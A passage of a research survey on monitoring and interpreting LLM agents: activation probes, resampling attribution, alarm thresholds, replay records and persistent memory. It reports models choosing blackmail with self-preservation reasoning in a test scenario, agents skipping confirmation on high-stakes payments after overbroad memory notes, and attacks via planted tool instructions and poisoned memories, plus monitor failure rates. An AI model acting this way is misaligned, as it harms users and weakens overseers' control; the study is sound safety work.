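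Rerunning the model on a piece of text doesn't reproduce the computation that produced it if the model wrote the text in a different context. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent the reasoning from another history, the activations at those tokens came from processing the reasoning alongside the new history. The model had reached the reasoning's conclusion in a different call.

These gaps matter less when the model writes less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes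 at most. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. As it improves, more of the work happens inside passes, where reading activations may be the only way to see it.

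## Explaining a whole task from a record of every pass

A record of every pass includes work from earlier passes that a record of one pass can miss. With an open model, such a record is easy to get, because anyone with the weights can recompute the activations from each call's exact tokens. But a task of 100 calls with 300-token replies takes about 30,000 passes, and someone still has to work out which of them explain what the agent did.

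### Three assumptions that agents break

Aghzal and colleagues argue that current methods for explaining a network make three assumptions, and that agents tend to break all of them.

The first assumption is that the causes of an output sit in a few components or token positions. This works well for simple facts. If you replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location, the answer changes from Paris to Rome, so you know which tokens to study. But a web agent's next click can depend on the task, the page, the available actions and everything the agent has done so far.

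Current methods also assume that comparable runs are available. Patching, for example, needs two runs that differ in one controlled way. A researcher can arrange this for a single step by taking one recorded call, changing a sentence in its context and patching between the two versions, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with the file locks. Following the effect of a change through later steps is harder, because the agent's context grows after every action and the page may change, so successive steps have no common baseline.

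The third assumption is that the system is closed, meaning nothing outside the model affects the result. The same click can work before a website update and fail after it, even if the activations are identical. The unread cleanup script is a more extreme case.

### Why a web agent invented page elements

Aghzal and colleagues illustrate these problems with the web agent that often chose actions missing from its list. They ran the agent on 300 tasks on live websites, with at most ten page interactions per task. About a third of its actions named page elements that did not exist. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, for example, the agent tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, but clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action.

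The logit lens suggested that the model was following a general plan for using websites. In the failed cases, layers 21 to 27 mostly decoded to generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the top word was often the Chinese word for "search". When the agent chose a valid action, the late layers decoded to text on the page.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible. In cases where the agent had chosen correctly, they multiplied one MLP's output by ten or added noise to one attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. Some caused errors, but not ones that resembled the natural errors. For example, one change turned a valid element name into "VAR-" followed by a long string of digits.

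Changing several components together also gave small gains. The best setting tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. At those rates, applying it to all 2,071 actions would fix about 60 and break about 33. Also tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 broke 21.7% of the valid actions.

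A linear probe could predict an invented action with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues trained another probe at the point where the agent starts to name an element, and used its direction to steer the model. This worked far better than the intervention behind the 8.9% figure, fixing 85% of the invented actions and breaking 7% of the valid ones. When they changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the share fixed fell to 58%. So the 8.9% figure doesn't mean that the failure can't be corrected inside the model. But the steering result doesn't show which components or list entries caused the error, so their point about the first assumption still holds.

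To test whether steps are comparable, they removed the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the task again. The agent invented an element in only 38% of these reruns. One step later, the original and the rerun chose the same action in 28.1% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this divergence was unavoidable because the rerun couldn't repeat the removed action.

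The case study covers one small model on one type of task, so it can show that component-level explanations sometimes fail, but not how often. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better. The failure is also easier to study than many others, because comparing an action with the list exposes the error at the step where it occurs. The case study therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that stay hidden for several steps. Aghzal and colleagues support the third assumption with a sound argument but no experiment.

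### Rerunning a task from an earlier step

Another approach avoids comparing activations between steps. Researchers return to a point in the record, let the model continue many times, and measure how the outcomes change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for sentences in a model's written reasoning. With $S_i$ for the original sentence and $T_i$ for a newly sampled one in its place, they define

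$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it continues from $T_i$. The symbol $\not\approx$ restricts the comparison to replacements with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match.

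They used a 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, and they sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so analysing one solution takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the correct answer. The share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply at that sentence. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately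 after each sentence, did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, sentences where the model planned or reconsidered earlier work influenced the answer more than sentences where it calculated.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. Blocking attention captures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

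Resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance if the model soon writes the same idea again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to four models in a scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, they used 20 runs that ended in blackmail.

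Some of the reasoning included apparent motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Completely removing such ideas barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, with a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 0.001–0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues note that their method uses only the text, so the models could have had a self-preservation goal that didn't depend on being written down.

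In another experiment, the cause of a model's wrong answers was spread across many sentences of its reasoning. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases where its reasoning followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied parts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. If an agent's error builds up like this, looking for one decisive step will fail.

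*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends resampling to agents that use tools. Suppose a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. If the agent makes the bad decision 40% of the time, resampling from either the lookup or the decision produces a wrong refund in 40% of runs, because the agent makes the decision again. Resampling from the tool call produces a wrong refund in nearly 100% of runs, because the decision is already fixed. Shah blames the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

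Some failures require two separate mistakes, so correcting either one would prevent the failure. For these, Shah divides responsibility using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and resampled steps. In a synthetic test where two steps contributed equally to the failure and a third was irrelevant, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. Shah has validated the method only on synthetic cases, where the right answer is known.

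These resampling methods need the recorded text and a way to run the model again, but not its activations, so people who can't access the model's internals can also use them.

### Alarms across many steps

A monitor that reads activations throughout a task has the same weakness as MultiMax on long inputs, because each reading is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40.1%, over ten independent readings and 64.2% over twenty. The true figure is lower if the same tasks tend to trigger the alarm repeatedly. Developers can account for both effects by setting the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of new harmless tasks will trigger the alarm, they need at least 59 independent harmless tasks, since $0.95^{59}$ is just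 under 0.05.

Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in tool results. Qwen2.5-7B attempted each task ten times, and the monitors read its activations just after it received the planted instruction. The readings came from repeated attempts rather than successive steps, but the same arithmetic applies. One monitor, which averaged the activations across the input, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the attack at least once.

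A second monitor read only the last token's activations. With a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 53% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 18.7% of the tasks with a harmless attempt. A monitor that used the text caught 58% with 20% false alarms, so the problem isn't specific to activations. The sample was slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 attacked tasks that Gao had set in advance.

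On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor read the activations before every browser action, about 13 times per run. Its AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so the monitor had to stay off.

Activations did help in two simpler settings, where they were read once per input. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, adding activations to a text monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64% and prediction of refusals from 61% to 72%.

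### Monitoring groups of agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a single compromised agent can mislead the rest. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look for agents whose activations differ from normal. They take the final layer's vector $h$ at the last token of each response and compare its direction with $\mu$, the average direction in harmless runs:

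$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\|h\|}\cdot\mu$$

The system flags an agent when $\delta$ exceeds about 0.12. Xu and colleagues tested it on five datasets with hidden instructions, manipulated tool results and poisoned memories. They compared its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of methods that analyse the network of messages between agents.

When the agents worked in synchronised rounds, activation monitoring averaged 0.94 and the best message-based method 0.71. When each agent worked at its own pace, the scores were 0.93 and 0.43. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 0.38, but that method's listed results average 0.43.) Accuracy stayed high in groups of 8 to 80 agents.

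The method scores each agent separately, so it can handle irregular timing but can't explain how the problem spread. It might flag four agents without showing which of them read the poisoned document first. To find out, a researcher would have to trace the messages between them, or change one message and rerun the group.

The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to have a capable language model read the messages. What counts as normal depends on the kind of work. Detection got worse when Xu and colleagues moved to a new subject area, although 50 to 100 harmless runs from that area were enough to recalibrate the detector.

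### What a complete record contains

To rerun a task from an earlier step, a researcher needs much more than the passes. The necessary items are:

| Item | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens of every call, including subagents' calls | To recompute the activations |
| Model version and sampling settings | To run the same network in the same way |
| Scaffold version, including prompts, tool definitions and stopping rules | To reproduce how $\Pi$ chose what the model read |
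| Tool outputs, scripts and their variables | To recover results that only code processed |
| State of files, databases and other systems at each step | To let the agent act differently from that point |
| Random seeds and how much of each random sequence the software had used | To reproduce chance events |

The tool outputs are enough to replay a task exactly as it happened. *The Log is the Agent*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that stores every model and tool response with a fingerprint of the request that produced it. When the same request comes up again, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model. But if a researcher changes step 5, the agent may ask at step 6 for a file it never opened in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes this point about fixed lists of responses. To continue the changed run, the researcher needs the files themselves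 or a working copy of the environment.

Reusing the original random seed doesn't guarantee that a run restored from a saved state will match the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of the language model to rule out variation from the model. They restored each state in a process with the same seed as the original run. With a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did.

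The saved states left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The restored runs started the sequence in a different place, so different tool calls failed. Comparing the copies or their final grades would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each saved state always matched one another and the final grades were the same in every run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, every restored run matched the original.

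Older logs often lack such details. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns the recorded code from the 71 failed runs in an archive of 147. How the original software handled its random numbers is unknown, so the study tries two possibilities, setting the seed once at the start or resetting it before every interaction.

A complete record can also expose secrets or personal data in prompts and tool arguments. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for recording and replaying agents, therefore removes sensitive values before saving anything. This is sensible, but replacing a password with a placeholder changes the tokens, so a researcher can no longer recompute the original activations exactly.

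### A mistake that surfaces ten steps later

Even a perfect record of every pass has to be interpreted. Suppose an agent handles refunds under a new policy that starts on "04/05/2026", by which the company means 4 May. At step 2, the agent reads the policy and writes "new policy applies from 5 April" in its notes. It then correctly looks up the customer, the orders and the payments. At step 12, it applies the new policy to an order from 20 April and refunds too much.

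The record contains the policy, the note and every pass. But the passes at step 12 contain no obvious error, because 20 April is after 5 April. A probe might correctly show that the model represents the order as eligible, and patching could show that the refund depends on the date in the note. To find the mistake, however, someone has to trace the note back to step 2 and check it against the policy.

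The researcher could then restore everything to step 2, change the note to "4 May" and let the agent continue 100 times, then do the same with the original note for comparison. If the agent refunds too much in 3 runs with the corrected note and 90 with the original, the note caused most of the problem. This still doesn't explain why the model misread the date. The activations at step 2 could help explain that, and the researcher now has only a few passes to examine.

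In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well current models can diagnose failures from complete transcripts. They used a simulated online shop where they could restore every step exactly. The 62 failed tasks averaged 66 steps. A model read the whole transcript, knowing that the task had failed, and chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. To exclude lucky recoveries, they subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action at that step.

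Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. There were five failures that no model could fix. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, but agreeing with other models about where a task went wrong clearly didn't guarantee a better repair. GPT-6 Astra picked the step most often blamed on 87% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came eighth for repairs.

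The test is strict because it allows only one correction, and some of the unrepaired failures may have needed two. It is also lenient because it accepts an effective correction made after the original mistake. In the refund example, changing the payment at step 12 to the right amount would count as a complete repair, even if the model that proposed the change never identified the misread date.

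## Memory that lasts between sessions

Suppose the refund agent saves its note "new policy applies from 5 April" in a memory file. A month later, the agent reads the note in a new session and refunds another customer too much. A record of every pass in that session would include the note, but not the policy document or the passes in which the agent misread its date. Between the two sessions, no pass would process the note unless another task loaded it.

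### Where passes occur in the life of a stored memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Dividing the loop a little further makes it clearer where a network processes the information:

| Stage | What usually happens | Where a pass occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saves a note with a tool call, or a separate memory manager writes one | In the agent's model or the manager's |
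| Storage | The entry stays in a file or database | Nowhere |
| Revision | A model merges and rewrites entries, or code deletes old ones | In the model that rewrites them, or nowhere |
| Selection | Software ranks entries by similarity to the current request, or a model chooses | In the model that chooses, if there is one |
| Reading back | The scaffold adds the selected entries to the context | In the agent's model |

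*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing an agent's memory. When the agent's own model saves a note, its forward passes generate every word. With an external manager such as Mem0, a separate process reads the conversation and selects what to keep, so someone who records only the agent's passes will miss the writing. A scaffold can also save the raw transcript, which takes no further passes.

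Repeatedly revising a memory can make it much less useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of maintaining a memory. Accuracy was 43.2% when a model kept rewriting its stored lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% when the agent kept the raw records. Each rewrite starts from the results of earlier rewrites, so small errors build up.

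Selection is necessary when the store is too large for the context. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) sets out the usual method. Each entry has a key, such as the earlier request that it answers. An embedding model, a network that turns text into a vector representing its meaning, encodes the key as $v_i$ and the current request as $v_q$. The score of entry $m_i$ is then

$$\text{score}(q, m_i) = w_i\,\frac{v_q \cdot v_i}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

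where $w_i$ is a weight for the entry's importance, which most systems set to 1. The software adds the $K$ entries with the highest scores to the context. The embedding model does process text at this stage, but it is a different network from the agent's, and it produces a vector instead of a next token.

### Two stores that differ in one entry

Suppose an agent that maintains a small company's software has 300 stored entries, and the scaffold loads the three with the highest scores. Two versions of the store, A and B, differ only in the text of entry 40. The entry's key in both is "upgrading the customer database", but its text is "back up the database first" in A and "skip the backup, it takes too long" in B.

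Today the user asks the agent to rename some columns in a sales spreadsheet. The top three entries score 0.74, 0.69 and 0.61. Entry 40 scores 0.12, so the scaffold leaves it out. Next month the user asks for a database upgrade, and entry 40 comes first with a score of 0.83. With $s$ for today's token sequence, $s'$ for next month's, and the same random seed,

$$\Pi(M_A, s) = \Pi(M_B, s), \qquad h_A = h_B, \qquad a_A = a_B$$

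$$\Pi(M_A, s') \ne \Pi(M_B, s')$$

Today's activations and actions are identical. Next month, if the agent follows its notes, it makes a backup only with store A.

The cleanup script that the agent hadn't read also left the activations unchanged, but it did its damage the same day. Entry 40 doesn't affect today's task at all. The independence result, $P(a \mid h, M) = P(a \mid h)$, holds today and will hold again next month, because it concerns only the action that a given call produces. Let $a'$ be next month's action and $h$ today's activations. Then

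$$P(a' \mid h, M) \ne P(a' \mid h)$$

even if we know exactly what the user will ask for. Someone who wants to predict the upgrade has to look in the store, where an ordinary file comparison would find the difference immediately.

In the example, "the agent's memory" can mean either stored state, which is everything in $M$, or state in use, which is the part of $M$ that the scaffold has placed in the current context for a pass to process. Reading activations can reveal state in use, but entry 40 is only stored state until next month.

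Most stored entries probably go unloaded most of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues added false memories about a user to a store of ordinary ones and had a language model select which to load. It retrieved the false entry in 90–98% of sessions on a related subject but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. Even when a related session loaded the entry, the agent acted on it 42–89% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task.

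Some systems load every memory entry instead of selecting some, and Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does this. Entry 40 would then be in the context today, and the activations would differ between A and B even though the agent renames the columns the same way in both. Claude Code loads the start of its memory file, so whether it loaded entry 40 would depend on how far down the file the entry was.

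### Otto's notebook

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between people's occurrent and dispositional beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently when the thought comes to mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time. On a common view, a dispositional belief is stored in memory and becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it to reason or plan. Does entry 40 then count as one of the agent's beliefs during the month when no pass reads it?

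Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, asked this question about a man with a notebook. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the museum, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was there before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

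Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs even before either opens his notebook. The case of stores A and B has the same structure, with the network in place of the body and entry 40 in place of the address.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of the information a person could look up as part of what that person believes. Otto rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting his notebook, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. For an agent's memory, the retrieval rates above fit the first two conditions fairly well, but the agents often didn't act on what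 they had retrieved, and someone else can plant an entry that the user never accepted.

Adams and Aizawa make the main objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerves make muscles contract without being part of them, and likewise Otto's reliance on his notebook doesn't make it part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa also hold that cognitive states must have some content that doesn't come from social convention, whereas ink on paper has meaning only by convention. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind but lists two main criticisms of it, the alleged fallacy and its supporters' lack of an account of what makes a process cognitive.

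Gertler's objection in *The Narrow Mind* is closer to the argument about activations. She argues that the notebook affects where Otto walks only by giving him an occurrent belief when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to the same place as Otto. Gertler concludes that only occurrent states are strictly mental, which also excludes Inga's belief while she isn't thinking about the museum. Clark and Chalmers call such a view extreme, but they allow that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief.

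If Gertler is right, an agent's unread entries aren't beliefs, and activations could still fully capture its mind in the strict sense. But both sides accept that Twin Otto will probably go to 51st Street, and we can predict this only by looking in his notebook. Similarly, we can predict what the agent with store B will do only by looking in its store, whether or not entry 40 counts as a belief.

### Experiments on carry-over between sessions

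In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. A feature called heartbeat regularly wakes the agent to check email, news and other sources. These checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, so what the agent reads enters the context even if the user never sees it.

The researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and ran five agents with different personalities on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a heartbeat, each agent read a misleading post. The post recommended software with a known security flaw, promoted a fictional financial product with a hidden weakness, or cited an academic paper that doesn't exist. The agent then did some ordinary tasks, and the user asked it, with varying insistence, to save its memories. None of these requests mentioned the post.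 Finally, the researchers started a fresh session and asked the agent to make a decision to which the post was relevant.

| Request to save | Claim saved | Later decision influenced | Later decision influenced, with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "oh and jot down anything interesting from today" | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request to save what the agent had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
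| Direct instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

The decision and the fresh session's starting point were the same in every row, so the differences come from what the earlier session wrote. The effect was much weaker when the misleading post was one of twenty in a feed. Even with the strongest request, it influenced only 17.8% of later decisions. Zhang and colleagues used a single model family and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose developers have since changed how it keeps heartbeat turns, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

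Pulipaka and colleagues tracked whether six newer models wrote, retrieved and used planted memories. The models differed most at the writing stage. When the agent's own model controlled its memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false entries meant to affect later actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. With an external manager, planted memories were written, retrieved and used in 41.0–73.9% of related conversations and 3.0–66.0% of related agent tasks.

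*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents do their work normally while following a planted rule. In one example, a company's records name Northstar Travel as the recipient of an expense payment, but an imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries. Once the agent has saved this as a rule, the researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine expense summary. The agent completes it and names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

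The tests covered OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in a later session 59–76% of the time. On average, in 56% of these cases it also completed the user's task without odd behaviour such as going in circles. A monitor that watches for disrupted work would miss those cases. The figures exclude cases where the agent never saved the rule. Saving was fairly likely because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

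In a test with Claude Code, the agent completed up to four unrelated sessions before the relevant task. Among agents that had initially saved the rule, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini, so the rule often lasted through several unrelated sessions. Wang and colleagues warn that other saved files may have carried some of the rule's influence. In a further test with instructions in web pages, six agents in each attacked group followed the rule even though the check had found no complete record of it in memory.

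### Catching an entry when the model reads it

A defender of activation reading can reply that a stored entry can't affect the model until it enters the context. Missing the entry earlier does no harm, because a monitor has another chance to detect it before the model acts on it. This is a good reply if the monitor's job is to stop a bad action rather than to predict it a month ahead.

A monitor could also intervene when memories are written. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ordinary documents from documents carrying a planted memory, with AUROC scores of 0.93–0.99 across six models. The best text scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the planted passage, so reading the text may be enough here too.

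But having the entry in the context helps only if the monitor can tell that something is wrong with it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that agents wrote during small, harmless coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent saved a note about this preference. In a new session, the same model handled a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment, in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

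Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary step less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. One of Sonnet's notes began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Nobody had attacked the agent, so a probe trained to find planted instructions would have nothing to detect. The note is dangerous only when combined with a task like the payment.

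To describe what went wrong, Liang and colleagues write $\text{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the original conversation $H$ justifies a habit, and $\text{sc}(m)$ for those that the note $m$ covers. A note is too broad if

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \ne \emptyset$$

meaning that it covers some situation the conversation didn't. They found that 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. But how broad a note was didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. Agents also overgeneralised from raw transcripts, which had kept the original scope, and skipped the step in 10–60% of cases. Checking the notes' wording is therefore not enough. Activations might help here, since they depend on how the model applies a note as well as on what the note contains. A monitor would still need the original conversation, or a record of its scope, to know that the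 permission covered only a chore.

Notes often lose this kind of background. Suppose a memory file contains the line "version 4.2 is ready for production". In one case the user tested the software and told the agent so, and in the other the agent read it in a stranger's post. Let $H$ now stand for which of these happened. If the line is the same in both cases and nothing else in the context gives a clue,

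$$I(H; h) \le I(H; x) = 0$$

so no probe can recover the source. Zhang and colleagues warn about exactly this with heartbeat, where a claim from outside can later appear to be the agent's own knowledge. The obvious remedy is to save the source with the claim. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording where a memory came from, when it is valid and in what setting it applies, but notes that existing stores often keep only the claim. A later rewrite could also remove these details.

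### Effects of entries that the agent does not read

An entry can also matter because the scaffold leaves it out. Suppose that during the month the agent saves three accurate notes in store A, on the coming upgrade's release date, login procedure and new features. They score 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86. Entry 40 still scores 0.83 but now comes fourth, so the scaffold doesn't load it, and the agent upgrades the database without a backup.

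Every entry the agent read was correct and harmless. The agent's activations are the same as they would be if entry 40 had never existed, so they can't reveal that the agent once had the right instruction. A monitor could still flag an upgrade without a backup, but that rule would have to come from somewhere other than this agent's activations. Someone has to compare the context with the store to find the omission.

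*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record is still stored but its rank has fallen too low for the agent to retrieve it. This becomes more likely as a store grows. *MemPoison* (2026) tested planted memories in stores of 50, 200 and 500 records. The planted memories did less harm in larger stores, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, which suggests that the software was retrieving fewer useful memories too.

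An agent's behaviour doesn't always show whether it failed to retrieve an entry or failed to use it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. The direct question may have retrieved an entry that the planning request didn't, or the entry may have been in the context both times without affecting the plan. The log of what the scaffold loaded would settle this. The planning activations would contain information about the allergy only in the second case.

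Some memory systems train an agent's experience into its weights instead of storing it as text, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes. The claim that an entry must still be read doesn't apply to these systems, because they have no entry to select or read back. The new weights do, however, affect the activations in every later pass. A researcher who recomputes old activations would need the weights as they were at the time, and probes fitted before an update might no longer be accurate after it.

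Other systems save key-value caches or other internal vectors and load them directly into a later pass, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls latent memory. This breaks the premise that external state affects the model only through tokens, so a log of the later call's tokens is no longer enough to recompute its activations. People also lose the main alternative to reading activations, because they can't read such a memory as text. They would have to interpret the saved vectors or study what the model does with them.

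## Tracing which stored memory changed a later action

Suppose the company's agent upgrades the database without making a backup. The log shows that the scaffold had loaded three notes, including one that read "skip the backup, it takes too long". That note is the obvious explanation, but the agent might have skipped the backup for some other reason.

### What it means for an entry to change an action

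An entry changed an action if the agent would have acted differently had the entry been absent or different, all else equal. Let $a(M)$ be the agent's action with the store $M$, given the same request, files and random seed. If we compare with deleting the entry, $m$ changed the action when

$$a(M) \ne a(M \setminus \{m\})$$

If we compare with rewriting it as $m'$, the condition is

$$a(M) \ne a\big((M \setminus \{m\}) \cup \{m'\}\big)$$

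These comparisons can give different answers. If this agent never makes backups without a reminder, deleting the note has no effect, but replacing it with "back up the database first" changes what the agent does. So we can't say whether the note caused the omission until we choose what to compare it with.

Random sampling complicates both comparisons. Suppose an agent makes a backup in 90 of 100 runs with a reminder and in 70 of 100 without one. The reminder clearly matters on average, but the agent would have skipped only 20 to 30 of those 90 backups without it, so the chance that any one of them depended on the reminder is 22–33%.

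The context may also contain the same information from another source, such as a user's request that already mentions a backup. And an effect can appear many steps later, as when the refund agent misread the policy's date.

### When two notes say the same thing

The simplest test is to delete an entry and run the agent again. Suppose entry 40 says "back up the database first" and entry 112 says "never upgrade the database without a backup". The agent follows either one:

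| Notes in the context | Does the agent make a backup? |
|---|---|
| 40 and 112 | Yes |
| Only 112 | Yes |
| Only 40 | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Deleting either note alone changes nothing, so by the definition above neither one caused the backup, although together they did. Deleting an irrelevant note, such as one about spreadsheet formatting, would also change nothing, so deleting entries one at a time can't distinguish a redundant entry from an irrelevant one.

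Entry 112 can hide the effect of entry 40 even if the agent never read entry 112. Suppose the scaffold loads three entries and entry 112 ranks fourth. If we delete entry 40 from the store, entry 112 moves up to third place and is loaded, so the agent still makes a backup. But in the original run, entry 40 was the only reminder in the context. To find out how it affected that run, we have to remove it from the context without letting another entry take its place.

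*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion to train a small model that manages an agent's memory of long conversations. After each stretch of conversation, another model answers quiz questions from the stored memories and cites the entries it used. The software then deletes a cited entry, searches the store again and repeats the question. The answer changed after 68% of deletions, and the researchers attribute most of the unchanged answers to duplicate or near-duplicate entries.

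Jia and colleagues had to write special quiz questions to trace which stored memory changed a later action. Removing the relevant part of the conversation made the model get 98.7% of these questions wrong, compared with 5.2% of the ordinary questions in their benchmark. Many ordinary questions have several pieces of supporting evidence, so deleting one has little effect. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect of the size they saw on ordinary questions would take about 340 repetitions.

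Nearly three-quarters of the entries never came up in any search of the store, so even without an experiment it's clear they couldn't have influenced the answers. Deleting all of them changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading.

### Running a task with and without a memory

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied how a memory affects a long series of actions, which deletion tests on quiz answers don't show. They ran web-browsing agents on each task with and without a short memory. The agents always picked the most probable token, so any difference between the runs came almost entirely from the memory.

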